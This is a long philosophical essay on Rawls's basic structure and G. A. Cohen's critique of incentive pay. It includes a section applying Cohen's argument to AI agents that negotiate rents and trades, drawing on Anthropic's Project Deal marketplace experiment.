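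Kordana and Tabachnick apply Rawls's principles to complete legal systems, including contract law, and ask which system best satisfies them. On their view, an individual lease, or even a doctrine of contract law, need not benefit the worst-off. The best system might include a minimum wage, or a rule that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, but it would leave people free to strike unequal bargains.

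Samuel Scheffler, who also places contract law inside the basic structure, considered a compromise in a 2014 lecture: contract law might only need to avoid making the worst-off worse off, and other values could settle the rest. He saw that this requirement tends to turn into a requirement to do the best possible for the worst-off. Suppose one version of contract law would give them a lifetime average of $30,000 a year and another would give them $29,000. Compared with the first, the second makes them worse off, so the compromise rules it out unless the comparison uses a lower baseline. Scheffler found no clear reason to choose one.

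Zanitelli takes a different middle position. He places much of private law (contract, property and tort) inside the basic structure because it greatly affects how the benefits and burdens of cooperation are divided. Some of it, such as liability for harm done by pets, probably matters too little to count. He thinks Rawls gave private law a secondary role because Rawls wanted other institutions to prevent concentrations of wealth. Rawls's reason was that rules for transactions must be simple. Zanitelli doubts this reason because people also have to be able to follow tax rules, and they hire experts to help with both. Legislators with evidence about particular laws should decide which institutions can best keep wealth dispersed.

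This reading seems the most convincing. If the basic structure comes first because of its deep effects, it is hard to exclude from it the law that governs every job and every lease. But including contract law does not show that it is a good tool for redistribution, and Kaplow and Shavell may be right about many particular rules. A legislature may therefore judge the disclosure law partly by what it does for the poorest tenants, and reject it if a housing supplement would help them more. Either way, Rawls would not require the landlord's agent to make that calculation when it names a rent.

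## Cohen's incentives argument and hard bargaining by AI agents

Rawls lets a landlord's agent name a rent, or a surgeon name a salary, without working out how it affects the people with the least. G. A. Cohen accepted the difference principle, but he denied that people who believe in it can make full use of that permission. *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (Cohen 1991) begins with the tax cut of March 1988, when Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's chancellor of the exchequer, lowered Britain's top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would work harder and that this would benefit the poor through higher tax revenue or better jobs. Cohen was willing to grant both claims for the sake of argument, but he asked who made them true.

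### The surgeon's choice

The earlier example of one surgeon and four cleaners assumed that everyone works just as hard at every tax rate. Cohen's argument begins once we drop that assumption. Suppose the surgeon earns $300,000 by working five days a week, while the cleaners still start with $20,000 each and split the tax she pays. At a 40 percent tax rate, she works all five days. If the rate rises to 60 percent, she will drop to three days and earn $180,000.

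| What the surgeon does | Tax she pays | What she keeps | Each cleaner's final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works five days at 40% | $120,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 |
| Works three days at 60% | $108,000 | $72,000 | $47,000 |
| Works five days at 60% | $180,000 | $120,000 | $65,000 |

A legislature that controls only the tax rate, and expects her to cut back if it rises, does best for the cleaners by staying at 40 percent. A gap of $130,000 between her and each of them then seems to satisfy the difference principle. But the third row is physically possible too, and the only obstacle is that she doesn't want to work five days at the higher rate. If she did, she would still have almost twice what a cleaner has.

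Cohen concludes that "necessary" has two meanings in Rawls's principle. On the strict reading, an inequality is necessary only if removing it would make the worst-off worse off regardless of people's intentions. The lax reading also counts inequalities that are necessary only because talented people refuse to work as hard for less. The strict reading permits little inequality in pay. If the surgeon would work five days at any tax rate, then on this reading the tax should be about 75 percent, which gives everyone $76,000.

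Cohen accepts compensation for grueling work because it makes people more equal. A surgeon could justify a tax cut on this ground if working five days at a 60 percent tax rate would leave her worse off than the cleaners, counting strain as well as money. Other highly paid people are bluffing when they warn that they will work less without the tax cut. Cohen sets them aside because they would work five days whatever the rate, so the factual claim behind the tax cut is false in their case.

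A third group might be unable to work as hard for less pay. Cohen doubts that many executives need the extra money to function, but Samuel Scheffler challenged this in a seminar after the lectures. A runner may need a rival to reach her fastest time, and pay might likewise produce effort that people can't make by choice alone. Cohen conceded that he had not ruled this out, and that egalitarians need a realistic account of what would motivate people instead. This concession seems more important than its place in the lectures suggests, because the whole argument depends on distinguishing the surgeon's inability from her unwillingness.

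### The kidnapper

One argument for paying a kidnapper is that children should be with their parents, and he will return the child only if the parents pay. A family friend could offer this argument in good faith, and in many cases the friend would be right. The kidnapper discredits himself by offering the same argument, because he himself makes the child's return depend on payment and has no excuse for doing so.

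Cohen builds a test from this example. A policy is fully justified only if any member of society could give the argument for it to any other member. An economist can tell the cleaners that a 60 percent tax would leave them poorer. The surgeon can tell them too, but a cleaner can then ask why she would work less when she would still be much better off than he is. She can't reply that the inequality is necessary to help him, because her own decision makes it necessary. If she feels no need to answer, Cohen thinks she is treating herself as outside the cleaner's community, like a foreign banker whose reactions a government has to plan around.

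Cohen does not regard surgeons as morally equivalent to kidnappers, and the two cases differ. A kidnapper leaves the family worse off than if they had never met him, whereas the surgeon's taxes more than double each cleaner's income even when she works only three days a week. Frye (2017) argues in *Incentives, Offers, and Community* that incentive pay is compatible with community. The surgeon might also say that her own hours make no difference because she is one of thousands, but Cohen answers that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could say the same.

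A libertarian surgeon could pass the test by saying that her labor belongs to her and that she may charge what she likes for it. Cohen rejects that view but admits that his argument does not apply to it. He is arguing against people who defend high pay only on the grounds that it benefits the poor, and he counts Rawls among them because Rawls does not base the case for high pay on desert or prior entitlement.

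If an argument for paying someone fails the test, that is no reason to withhold the money. Parents should usually pay a ransom, and if surgeons will work less under a higher tax rate, a legislature should probably keep the lower one. Cohen says that incentive pay may sometimes be "the best injustice we can get", but he objects to calling the result just.

### The dilemma

In his 1997 article *Where the Action Is* and his Gifford lecture *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, Cohen puts the argument as a dilemma that either the talented accept the difference principle or they do not.

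Cohen asks whether the talented people who demand incentive pay accept Rawls's difference principle, which holds that inequalities are unjust unless the worst-off need them. If they don't, a government may still apply the principle to them, treating their demands as a fact to be managed. But Rawls says that the members of a just society themselves accept its principles of justice, so this society has at best a just government. If they do accept the principle, they have to explain why they demand higher pay, since the worst-off need them to have it only because they demand it. In either case, Cohen argues, ordinary incentive pay has no place in a society that is just by Rawls's own standard.

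The usual reply to Cohen is that the difference principle applies to institutions and not to choices made within them, an objection that needs separate treatment. Lloyd, in *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, argues instead that Cohen misunderstands what Rawls was trying to do and how liberal Rawls's ideal society is. Johannsen, in *Cohen on Rawls*, draws on Cohen's later claim, in *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, that the difference principle is a practical rule for running a society, which mixes justice with other values such as efficiency. If so, Johannsen argues, Cohen was wrong to claim earlier that Rawls must extend the principle to personal choices to be consistent, even though justice itself may still apply to those choices.

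### A prerogative to favor oneself

The surgeon might answer more modestly that the cleaners' interests matter, but that she is also entitled to some life of her own. Scheffler calls this kind of permission an agent-centered prerogative. It lets a person give her own interests more weight than other people's, up to a point, even when this leaves them worse off. Cohen does not reject it, and says only an extreme moral rigorist would.

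How large a prerogative would she need? At 40 percent, her fourth and fifth days bring her $72,000 a year after tax, and she works them. At 60 percent they would bring her $48,000, and she stays home. Two days off a week are therefore worth somewhere between $48,000 and $72,000 a year to her. Call that value *V*. Working the two days at the higher rate would cost her *V* minus $48,000 on balance, which is at most $24,000, and it would bring the four cleaners $72,000 between them. If she may count her own interests *M* times as heavily as theirs, she may refuse when

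*M* × (*V* − $48,000) is greater than $72,000.

If *V* is close to $72,000, an *M* slightly above 3 is enough. If *V* is $50,000, the surgeon would need an *M* above 36. A dollar probably matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon, which would raise both thresholds for *M*. So a moderate prerogative excuses a surgeon who badly wants her days off but not one who is nearly indifferent, and the tax office cannot tell them apart.

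Cohen argues that a modest prerogative to favor one's own interests could not justify the extremes of wealth and poverty in the Britain of his day. He also argues that this prerogative and the lax difference principle permit different inequalities. Under the lax principle, the government sets its tax by predicting what talented people will do, so the tax may take more or less than a fair compromise between self-interest and service would. Someone who defends her salary as a fair compromise is therefore not relying on the difference principle.

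The second point is good, but the first is weaker, as Estlund (1998) observes in a footnote in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*. Rawls never defended Britain's actual inequalities, and the relevant comparison is with a society that already satisfies his principles. Cohen acknowledges in the lectures that his reply does not settle that case.

### Motives other than self-interest

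Estlund mainly argues that Cohen cannot allow self-interest without also allowing other motives. If the surgeon may favor herself, she may surely favor people she loves, and Estlund calls this the motive of affection. He adds that some moral reasons outweigh the claims of the worst-off. For example, a man who carelessly drove over his rich neighbor's prize garden owes the neighbor the time to repair it, even if he could spend those hours producing free educational software. Other moral reasons are weaker than the claims of the worst-off but still weighty enough that a person may act on them.

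His central case is about two brothers who share their family home. Paul makes about $30,000 running a small restaurant, which he enjoys. Peter keeps house, which he finds tolerable but burdensome, and would like to be a musician. Paul dreams of being a doctor in a poor area and has no wish to be rich. But he won't retrain for less than $100,000 a year, because on less Peter couldn't afford to pursue music while still managing the household. Paul thinks it would be unfair to follow a second dream before his brother has had the chance to follow one.

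Paul's demand produces inequality, but the poor get their doctor only if someone meets it. Cohen could call the outcome unjust, but he would then be telling Paul, in the name of fraternity, to put strangers ahead of his brother. In Estlund's more everyday examples, Carl will take the more productive job only if it pays enough to keep his aging mother in her own home instead of a cheaper group home, and Mary needs higher pay to send her children to college.

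Estlund agrees with Cohen that a just society would have an ethos that condemns unlimited selfishness. But decent people acting within that ethos would still ask for unequal pay, and no one knows how much inequality would result. He therefore doubts that the difference principle is very egalitarian, and suggests that Rawls's demand for roughly equal political influence may limit inequality more. He also thinks institutions should aim to satisfy the principles of justice, while individuals may use their prerogatives. This keeps a division of moral labor but doesn't permit people to be as grasping as the law allows.

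This seems the best reply to Cohen on pay. It defeats his conclusion that just people would do almost entirely without incentives. But it doesn't help the surgeon who just wants as much as she can get, and Cohen's question was meant for her.

### Freedom of occupation

In one of Cohen's examples, a woman has the skill to be a doctor or a gardener and would rather garden. Society could pay her extra to practice medicine, which sacrifices equality, or order her to do it, which sacrifices her freedom. If it does neither, patients lose a doctor. Thrasher and Hankins (2013) describe Cohen's problem as a tension between equality, freedom and welfare. Cohen's ethical solution is that she freely chooses medicine at ordinary pay because she believes in equality.

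Critics reply that this is not much of a freedom. A blog post on the example, *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, defends Cohen with the case of someone who believes in helping old ladies across the road. That person does not become less free when an old lady needs help, because people's own moral beliefs are "not shackles on our freedom". This is convincing for a favor that takes a minute, but a medical career takes forty years. A woman who is legally free to practice any trade but can practice only one in good conscience has lost something, even if no one has coerced her. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, also appeals to freedom of occupation, and argues that citizens of a Rawlsian society can justify their incentive pay to one another. The personal prerogative is probably strongest in the choice of work, because that choice shapes so much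 of a life.

An economist's objection to Cohen's ethos is that nobody could follow it. John Q (2009), in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (late entrant)*, gives the example of a bricklayer who is not among the worst-off and wants to know how many extra hours he owes. He would have to know when he had become badly off enough to stop, and whether he was already trying harder than others. The philosopher Chris Bertram replied in the comments that what justice is and what people can observe are separate questions. Cohen expected people to absorb norms of restraint and follow them without much thought, as they follow other norms. But the bricklayer would still need a norm that specifies roughly how many hours to work.

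### When the bargainer is an AI agent

Cohen's surgeon bargains for herself, but the agent in the lease case bargains for the firm that owns the apartment. The agent tells the tenant that the owner will not accept less than $1,900. If the firm would take $1,800, this is a bluff and the statement is false. But if the firm has decided to leave the apartment empty at any lower rent, the statement is true, and the agent is describing the firm's decision in the third person.

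In Cohen's argument, it matters whether the speaker can refer to the rich in the third person. When a poor man complains that the rich should not demand so much, a bystander can answer that this has nothing to do with him, but the same answer makes no sense from a rich man, who is one of the people making the demand. Cohen noticed that rich people often speak of their own choices as if they were outside their control. When a principal bargains through an AI agent, the agent can truthfully say that it did not set the minimum its principal will accept, and the principal, who did, is not in the conversation.

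The agent has none of the surgeon's excuses either. It gets no share of the rent, gives up no evenings to negotiate, has no mother to keep at home, and works just as hard when its target is modest. Only someone with a life to lead can have a prerogative to favor themselves, so any prerogative that justifies hard bargaining must be the principal's. The principal also has a harder time pleading burden, since haggling through an agent takes almost no effort and causes her almost no embarrassment.

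Cohen's question is therefore one for the people behind the agent. The principal chooses the target and the walk-away point. The developer decides how hard the model bargains when it has no instructions on this, and this default matters because many people will say little more than "get me a good price". Anthropic made such a choice when it asked Claude to be considerate toward the other side. A developer whose models act for both landlord and tenant may not care what the rent is, but it has a commercial interest in selling the more capable model.

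### Project Deal

An experiment with real goods gives some idea of how much the model and the instructions each matter. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a week-long classified market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and did not consult their principals once trading began.

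The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, and they did not learn which run was real until they had completed a survey about all four. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

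The table gives the main differences. The last column shows how likely a gap at least that large would be if there were no true difference, and researchers usually want a figure below 0.05.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed with Opus instead of Haiku | 2.07 more per person | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells, with an Opus seller | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
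| Price of the same item, with an Opus seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, with an Opus buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals on a seven-point scale, with Opus | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Price from sellers who asked for aggression, allowing for their asking prices | $0.95 higher | 0.275 |
| Price paid by buyers who asked for aggression | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

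The price gaps are large for goods with a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. In the most striking example, a broken folding bicycle sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus, between the same seller and buyer. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. The two average price effects nearly cancel, so by these estimates the price would rise by only 23 cents if both sides moved from Haiku to Opus. As far as price goes, then, the better model is worth having mainly because the other side may not have it.

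The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Survey participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Cohen's test relies on someone asking the better-off party to explain herself, and a seller who thinks $38 was a fair price for his bicycle has no reason to ask.

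Instructions seemed to matter less. Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to start with lowball offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the asking prices they had given in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. They may have had better things to sell. A principal's greed may also affect the sale price through the number she names rather than the tone she asks her agent to take.

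This null result is less solid than the finding about models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and Claude read the interviews to decide which ones counted as aggressive. The estimate for aggressive buyers is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from paying roughly $3 less per item to paying $4 more. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, so the experiment can't rule out that a tough instruction saves a buyer as much as a better model does.

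Other limits apply to the whole study. The participants were volunteers from the company that made both models, trading small items with coworkers in a market that was not designed to be adversarial. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. An average fairness score near 4 could also result from some deals favoring sellers and others favoring buyers. The price comparisons cover completed sales, and Opus may have been better at finding promising trades as well as at haggling. The results don't show what would happen between a property company and a tenant with a month to find a home.

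Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Anthropic reports that Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiating ability. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics do affect how well their agents perform, which Anthropic acknowledges is in some tension with its own result. That a stronger model gives an advantage looks better established than that people's instructions make no difference.

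### Lawyers, brokers and the limits of the charge

In his lectures, Cohen criticizes people who defend an inequality as necessary for the poor when they themselves make it necessary. A landlord who takes $1,940 because the tenant will pay it is not yet doing this. The firm would be doing it if it told the city council that, unless its agents could charge as much as tenants would pay, it would build fewer apartments and the poorest tenants would suffer. The council might have to take the warning seriously, but it could still ask the firm why it would build fewer apartments.

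Cohen also makes a wider claim, that people who accept the difference principle should let it restrain their everyday economic choices, so a rich landlord should not squeeze a poor tenant even if she never mentions the poor. But this claim does not support a general rule that agents should bargain less hard. If the tenant is one of the cleaners and the landlord is the surgeon, Cohen's view allows the tenant's agent to push for $1,800, as long as it is honest. The restraint should come from the tenant's side if the tenant is the surgeon and the landlord is a retired couple living on the rent. An agent that has only a listing and a budget will often be unable to tell which case it is in.

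A human lawyer negotiating the lease would press just as hard, and most people would think well of her for it. Her client relies on her, and Estlund could count her duty to him among the moral reasons that do not taint an unequal result. But the client doesn't share that reason. The lawyer's duty explains why she pushes for $1,940 once he has asked her to, but not why he asked. Likewise, an AI agent's loyalty may be proper without justifying the demand it serves.

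Cohen could ask human representatives to defend their own pay as well as the client's demand, since a broker on commission gains from a higher rent and a lawyer charges a fee. An AI agent has no pay to defend, so the question becomes what the developer charges and who can afford the better model. But a lawyer can tell a client in private that a demand is shabby, and she may have to make that demand face to face with the person who will pay. Cohen observes that ordinary excuses sound feeble in front of the people who lose out. In Project Deal, the agents could not go back to their principals, and no one had to face the other side until the deal was done. A developer could partly make up for this by having agents check with the principal before they press an advantage over someone who is plainly struggling.

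Cohen's charge applies to hard bargaining for a client when the client is much better off than the other side and wants more than a reasonable prerogative allows. The charge is against the client, and against the developer only for the defaults it sets and the terms on which it sells access. But if the results from Project Deal hold up elsewhere, an ethos of restraint among clients would address only part of the problem. A considerate landlord who tells a strong agent to be nice could still get a higher rent than a greedy landlord with a weak agent, and her tenant might rate the deal as fair.

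## The basic structure objection and Cohen's reply

The surgeon who works less when her taxes rise could answer Cohen that the difference principle is a standard for tax rates and property law, and that nobody has to apply it to their own working week. She would not need to plead exhaustion or claim a right to favor herself. She pays what she owes under a tax system that does as well for the cleaners as any tax system can, and she thinks justice requires no more of her.

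This is the basic structure objection to Cohen's argument about incentives. Hodgson's *Why the Basic Structure?* (2012) sets out the reading of Rawls behind it. On that reading, individuals do their part for justice by obeying the rules of the basic structure and doing what is necessary to sustain it, and they need not try to help the worst-off through their personal choices. Cohen replied in *Where the Action Is*, an essay on the site of justice, his term for the kind of thing to which principles of justice apply.

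### The argument in eight steps

Cohen summarizes the dispute in eight steps. The first three are his criticism of incentive pay, the next three are the objection to that criticism, and the last two are his replies.

1. The citizens of a just society adhere to its principles of justice.
2. People do not adhere to the difference principle if they seek as much as they can get in daily life.
3. So citizens who live by the difference principle are less acquisitive than the case for incentive pay assumes.
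4. Principles of justice apply to the basic structure and nothing else.
5. So citizens can adhere to the difference principle however acquisitive they are within that structure.
6. So step 2 lacks justification.
7. Step 5 conflicts with much of what Rawls says about citizens.
8. Step 4 is untenable.

Step 1 comes from Rawls, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 is less secure than it looks, even if step 4 is true, because people may have to restrain themselves to keep good institutions in place. As Nagel feared, an acquisitive surgeon may vote to abolish the tax that supports the cleaners. But that is an objection to her vote, not to the hours she works.

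Step 4 overstates Rawls's position. Ronzoni, in *Two Concepts Of The Basic Structure, And Their Relevance To Global Justice*, points out that Rawls calls many things just or unjust, including laws, attitudes and people. Rawls claims only that the justice of a *society* depends on its basic structure, and that different principles apply to individuals. In the online discussion of Robeyns's (2009) *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)*, Jon Mandle cites a passage in which Cohen grants that Rawls could call it unjust to appoint one candidate over another on a whim, even where the rules allow it. Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, likewise denies that Rawls's restriction lets people pursue selfish interests unchecked. So Rawls can criticize a greedy surgeon, but he can't say that her greed and her colleagues' greed make their society less just, as Cohen thinks they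 do.

Cohen claims only that his two replies, if they succeed, show that everyday choices are not exempt from justice simply because they are everyday choices. This does not establish that the difference principle applies to the surgeon's hours, since someone could accept both replies and still see her as a player in a game who follows the rules and scores as many points as she can. Cohen rejects that view of her, but he relies on his earlier argument about incentives to refute it.

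### Fraternity, dignity and daily life

The reply in step 7 uses three of Rawls's own remarks. In one, Rawls compares a society that follows the difference principle to a family whose members don't want to gain unless the others gain too. A surgeon who takes the highest pay she can get has no such wish, but lacking it does not violate a principle that applies only to institutions.

Rawls also thinks the worst-off can bear their position with dignity, because they know that any less unequal arrangement would leave them with less. A cleaner on $50,000 may know that no tax rate would give him more, but he also knows that he would have $65,000 if the surgeon paid 60 percent in tax and kept working five days a week.

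The third remark is that people in a just society act from its principles in their daily lives, and by doing so express their nature as free and equal persons. Cohen asks how they could celebrate this without hypocrisy while trying to get as much as they can for themselves.

Rawls could answer the objection by keeping the restriction and dropping the remarks. Cohen reports that Rawls was inclined to drop the third remark, having decided that *A Theory of Justice* was wrong to treat the two principles in some respects as a comprehensive conception of justice. But without the remarks, Rawls can no longer promise fraternity, dignity or the full realization of people's moral nature.

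Rawls could probably give up the comparison to a family. Dignity is harder to give up, because he counts the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society has to distribute. A Rawlsian might say that the cleaner can take comfort in the law, since his fellow citizens make it together and it treats him as well as any law could. That comfort has some value, but the cleaner might prefer to have the $15,000.

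### Law and custom

Step 8 doesn't depend on remarks that Rawls could withdraw. Cohen asks what the basic structure includes. Sometimes Rawls seems to mean coercive law, which covers the constitution, the legislation that implements it and other central policies. Elsewhere he means the major social institutions, and he sometimes includes the family, which rests much more on custom and expectation than on law. Cohen argues that restricting principles of justice to the basic structure fails on either reading.

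Cohen argues that it would be arbitrary to count only coercive law as part of the basic structure. In his example, both spouses have jobs, but people expect the wife to do more of the housework. No statute requires this, and family law may treat husbands and wives identically. Yet if she does fifteen hours a week more than he does, she works an extra 780 hours a year, or nearly twenty forty-hour weeks, and she will find it harder to take a promotion. Rawls makes the basic structure the primary subject of justice because its effects are profound. These expectations affect lives as deeply as the legal institutions he includes, and children encounter them long before they encounter tax law.

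Now suppose that the basic structure includes the family. Legislators make a statute and other people then choose what to do under it, but no legislator made the expectation about housework. It exists because husbands leave the dishes and relatives comment on the state of the kitchen, and each couple that conforms adds to the pressure on the next. Criticism also has little force when the critics don't do what they ask of others, so the pressure depends on how people behave. Cohen still distinguishes the custom from the conduct that sustains it, but he thinks it makes no sense to call the custom unjust and exempt the conduct, so justice would also apply to how couples divide the housework.

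Cohen's argument doesn't need the claim that conduct partly makes up the structure. Some parents regularly pay for their sons' higher education but not their daughters', and the effects of this practice are profound enough to meet Rawls's test whether or not it belongs to the structure of the family. Cohen adds that even law depends on conduct, since a statute shapes a society only if people broadly comply with it, but he regards this as extra support that his argument can do without.

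Cohen's charge of arbitrariness is the weakest part of his reply. He asks what reason Rawls could have for putting the basic structure first, other than its profound effects. But as Hodgson notes, Rawls also thought that only institutions could keep background conditions fair. A legislature can change an inheritance tax on a given date, but nobody can repeal a custom. This is a good reason to look to the law first when repairing an injustice, but it doesn't justify denying that the injustice exists, since the wife with 780 extra hours of work has a complaint whether or not a legislature can help her.

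In the discussion that Robeyns began, Mandle defends Rawls on different grounds. He argues that Cohen starts from a fair pattern of benefits and burdens and judges laws, attitudes and choices by whether they help produce it, while Rawls's pure procedural justice has no such starting pattern. Chris Bertram answered that Rawls picks institutions partly for their tendency to benefit the worst-off, so anything else that regularly affects the result belongs in the theory too.

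Rawls's view can look circular, since just institutions seem to depend on just distributions, and just distributions on just institutions. Andrew Lister replied that Rawls judges institutions by comparing social positions, not the holdings of particular people. We can compare how cleaners as a group would do under two tax systems without knowing whether any one cleaner's income is just. This distinction removes the circularity, but attitudes still matter when we judge institutions, because an attitude that surgeons share can lower the position of cleaners as a group.

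### Executive pay in 1988

Cohen's other case concerns pay. In 1988, top executives earned 6.5 times as much as production workers in West Germany and 17.5 times as much in the United States. Cohen thinks it implausible that the smaller gap made German industry less productive. He infers that an ethos friendlier to equality kept executives working well for less, and that the worst-paid were better off as a result. An ethos, for Cohen, is the set of sentiments and attitudes that explains a society's normal practices and informal pressures. On his view, West Germany therefore did better by the difference principle than it would have with American attitudes to pay, but Rawls can't say so because the smaller gap came from an ethos rather than from law.

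Cohen finds a similar ethos in Britain between 1945 and 1951, when the common project of rebuilding after the war moderated people's desire for gain. He guesses that many British executives who made five times what their workers did could meet American executives who made fifteen times what their workers did and feel no urge to press for more pay.

Thomas Pogge replied that part of the difference in executive pay between Germany and America came from law. American law treated stock options very favorably and let companies keep them off their balance sheets, where shareholders might have noticed and objected. German law also gave employees seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, which may have held executive pay down. We can't tell from the pay ratios alone how much of the difference came from law and how much from ethos.

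They also do not show that the worst-paid gained much. The difference between the two ratios equals 11 workers' wages for each executive. In a firm with one such executive and 1,000 workers, sharing that sum equally would raise each worker's pay by 1.1 percent. With 20 such executives, the raise would be 22 percent. The case illustrates how an ethos could help the worst-off, but it is weak evidence that one did.

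### Injustice without blame

Cohen says that his argument doesn't require blaming the husbands and executives who produce these injustices. People can call a law unjust without deciding whether the legislators who passed it deserve blame, and he thinks they can judge a pattern of conduct in the same way. Even someone who thought individuals were not at all responsible for their choices could accept that the pattern is unjust.

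He discusses blame anyway, and describes two opposite mistakes. One is to excuse people completely because they are only doing what everyone does. People do have choices. Some choose against their upbringing and their interests, and the practice continues only because the rest don't. The other mistake is to blame each conventional husband as if he had invented sexism himself. Social conditioning is strong, and breaking with custom can require great personal sacrifice. An acquisitive ethos can therefore have profoundly unjust effects even though the people shaped by it are much less unjust themselves.

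That burden can ease over time. Cohen calls the first husbands who changed in response to feminist criticism moral pioneers, because they made change easier for the husbands who followed. Recycling spread the same way. The first people to save their paper and plastic looked like cranks, but eventually it became awkward not to join in. Cohen admits that he doesn't know whether restraint about money could spread like this. One reason for doubt is that neighbors can see whether a surgeon recycles, but not how much more she could have charged.

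### Whether justice has to be checkable

Andrew Williams turned this difficulty into an objection in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998). He holds that the basic structure consists of public rules, meaning that people can know that the rules apply to everyone, what they require in a particular case, and how far others comply. A custom can meet this standard without being law, since everyone in a household may know whose job it is to do the dishes and whether she has done them. Rawls can then include some customs in the basic structure without including every choice, which gives him an answer to Cohen's dilemma.

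An ethos of economic restraint fails the test. Cohen allows the surgeon a prerogative, so whether she complies depends on how much she values her two days off. Her colleagues can't tell how much she values them, and she may not be sure herself. An AI agent would make only part of compliance easier to check. A landlord's instruction to her agent to get the highest possible rent might be on record, but not how badly she needs the money.

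Cohen denies that justice has to be checkable. According to a review of his later book, *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, he thinks Rawls is wrong to treat publicity as a desirable feature of principles of justice, and at best offers rules suitable for regulating a society. Cohen's denial is plausible as a claim about justice, since an employer who turns away black applicants, and hides the reason even from himself, treats them unjustly even though nobody can verify it. But it leaves Cohen open to Johannsen's objection that the difference principle is itself only a rule of regulation.

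A more modest answer is that a norm can guide people without being exact. Postwar Britain had no formula for how much pay an executive could acceptably want, but people could probably recognize a profiteer. A husband who does one hour of housework a week can't excuse himself by saying that a fair share is hard to measure. Many people will be unsure whether they comply with a rough norm, but the surgeon who wants as much as she can get clearly violates it.

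Checking may matter more if the duty depends on what other people do. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) partly defends the basic structure objection by arguing that some duties of justice are conditional on reciprocity. If the surgeon owes restraint only when other well-paid people show it, and she can't see whether they do, she may never know that she owes it. The article doesn't extend the condition to all duties, because people also owe some of them to third parties. It also allows that some exploitation may be unconditionally wrong, but denies that talented people who accept market wages are guilty of that kind. Reciprocity is a better excuse for the surgeon than secrecy, although it would no longer hold in a society where restraint was visibly common.

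### What institutions could change

Ronzoni shares Cohen's view that a society with sexist families is unjust, but traces the injustice to the society's institutions. She imagines a society that bans sex discrimination and gives girls an equal chance of entering selective schools, but where family pressure keeps them from applying. Cohen would say that this society is unjust despite its just basic structure. Ronzoni thinks the basic structure is unjust too, because its institutions fail to bring about the conditions people created them to bring about.

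In another of her examples, women already receive a good education, because people expect a good wife to supervise her children's studies and run stimulating dinner parties, but custom keeps them out of public life. More training would not solve this problem. A just basic structure would instead protect women who defied the custom and make it easier to defy. Ronzoni (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, concludes more generally that institutions can be unjust because they fail to respond to the society around them, even if they impose no unjust rules.

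Joshua Cohen, an American philosopher unrelated to G. A. Cohen, had made a related point about attitudes in *Taking People as They Are?* (2001). Institutions shape what people want, so a legislature that follows the difference principle can't take the surgeon's acquisitiveness as given. Suppose that a reform of medical training would lead her to work four days instead of three at a 60 percent tax rate. She would earn $240,000 and pay $144,000 in tax, and each cleaner would have $56,000, compared with $50,000 at the 40 percent rate. If the reform costs little, the difference principle already favors both it and the higher tax, even if no one applies the principle to personal choices.

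This covers much of what G. A. Cohen wanted from an ethos, but the surgeon still works one day a week less than it would take to give each cleaner $65,000. If no permissible reform could close the remaining $9,000 gap, a Rawlsian has to call the society just. Robeyns raised the same problem about gender. Laws may do little to change norms, and government may have no legitimate way to do what would change them. Lister replied that policy might still offset the norms' effects on women's prospects. He allowed that if this failed too, the only alternative might be an individual duty to help develop a more egalitarian ethos. Bertram thought Cohen could accept that nothing should be done and still deny that such a society was just.

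### Which customs count

Another participant in that discussion held that a norm concerns social justice only when its effects spill over from one domain into another. On this view, an unequal division of housework becomes a problem of justice when, for example, employers design jobs for people who have a partner at home. Robeyns doubts that anyone can separate the two domains, because norms are everywhere and interact with institutions.

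Hodgson's more exact test is whether something exerts a controlling influence on people's ability to adopt and pursue a plan of life. He compares being born into a society to being born in the middle of a game that one has to play and whose rules cover much of one's life. Family structure has a controlling influence, and so does a sexist ethos, because it deeply affects how other institutions work. He thinks an ethos that allows talented people to hold out for higher pay lacks this influence, as long as the basic structure already satisfies the difference principle. The cleaner has less money than he might, but he can still decide what to do with his life. Hodgson adds that such an ethos is more likely to control people's lives where institutions are unjust and leave the poor highly vulnerable.

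If Hodgson is right, someone can condemn the sexist household without objecting to the surgeon's hours. Rondel argues in *G.A. Cohen and the Logic of Egalitarian Congruence* that Cohen needs a criterion for when principles for institutions should extend to personal life, and doubts that he can supply one. For example, most people think a country should choose its government by vote, but few think a family has to decide bedtime by vote.

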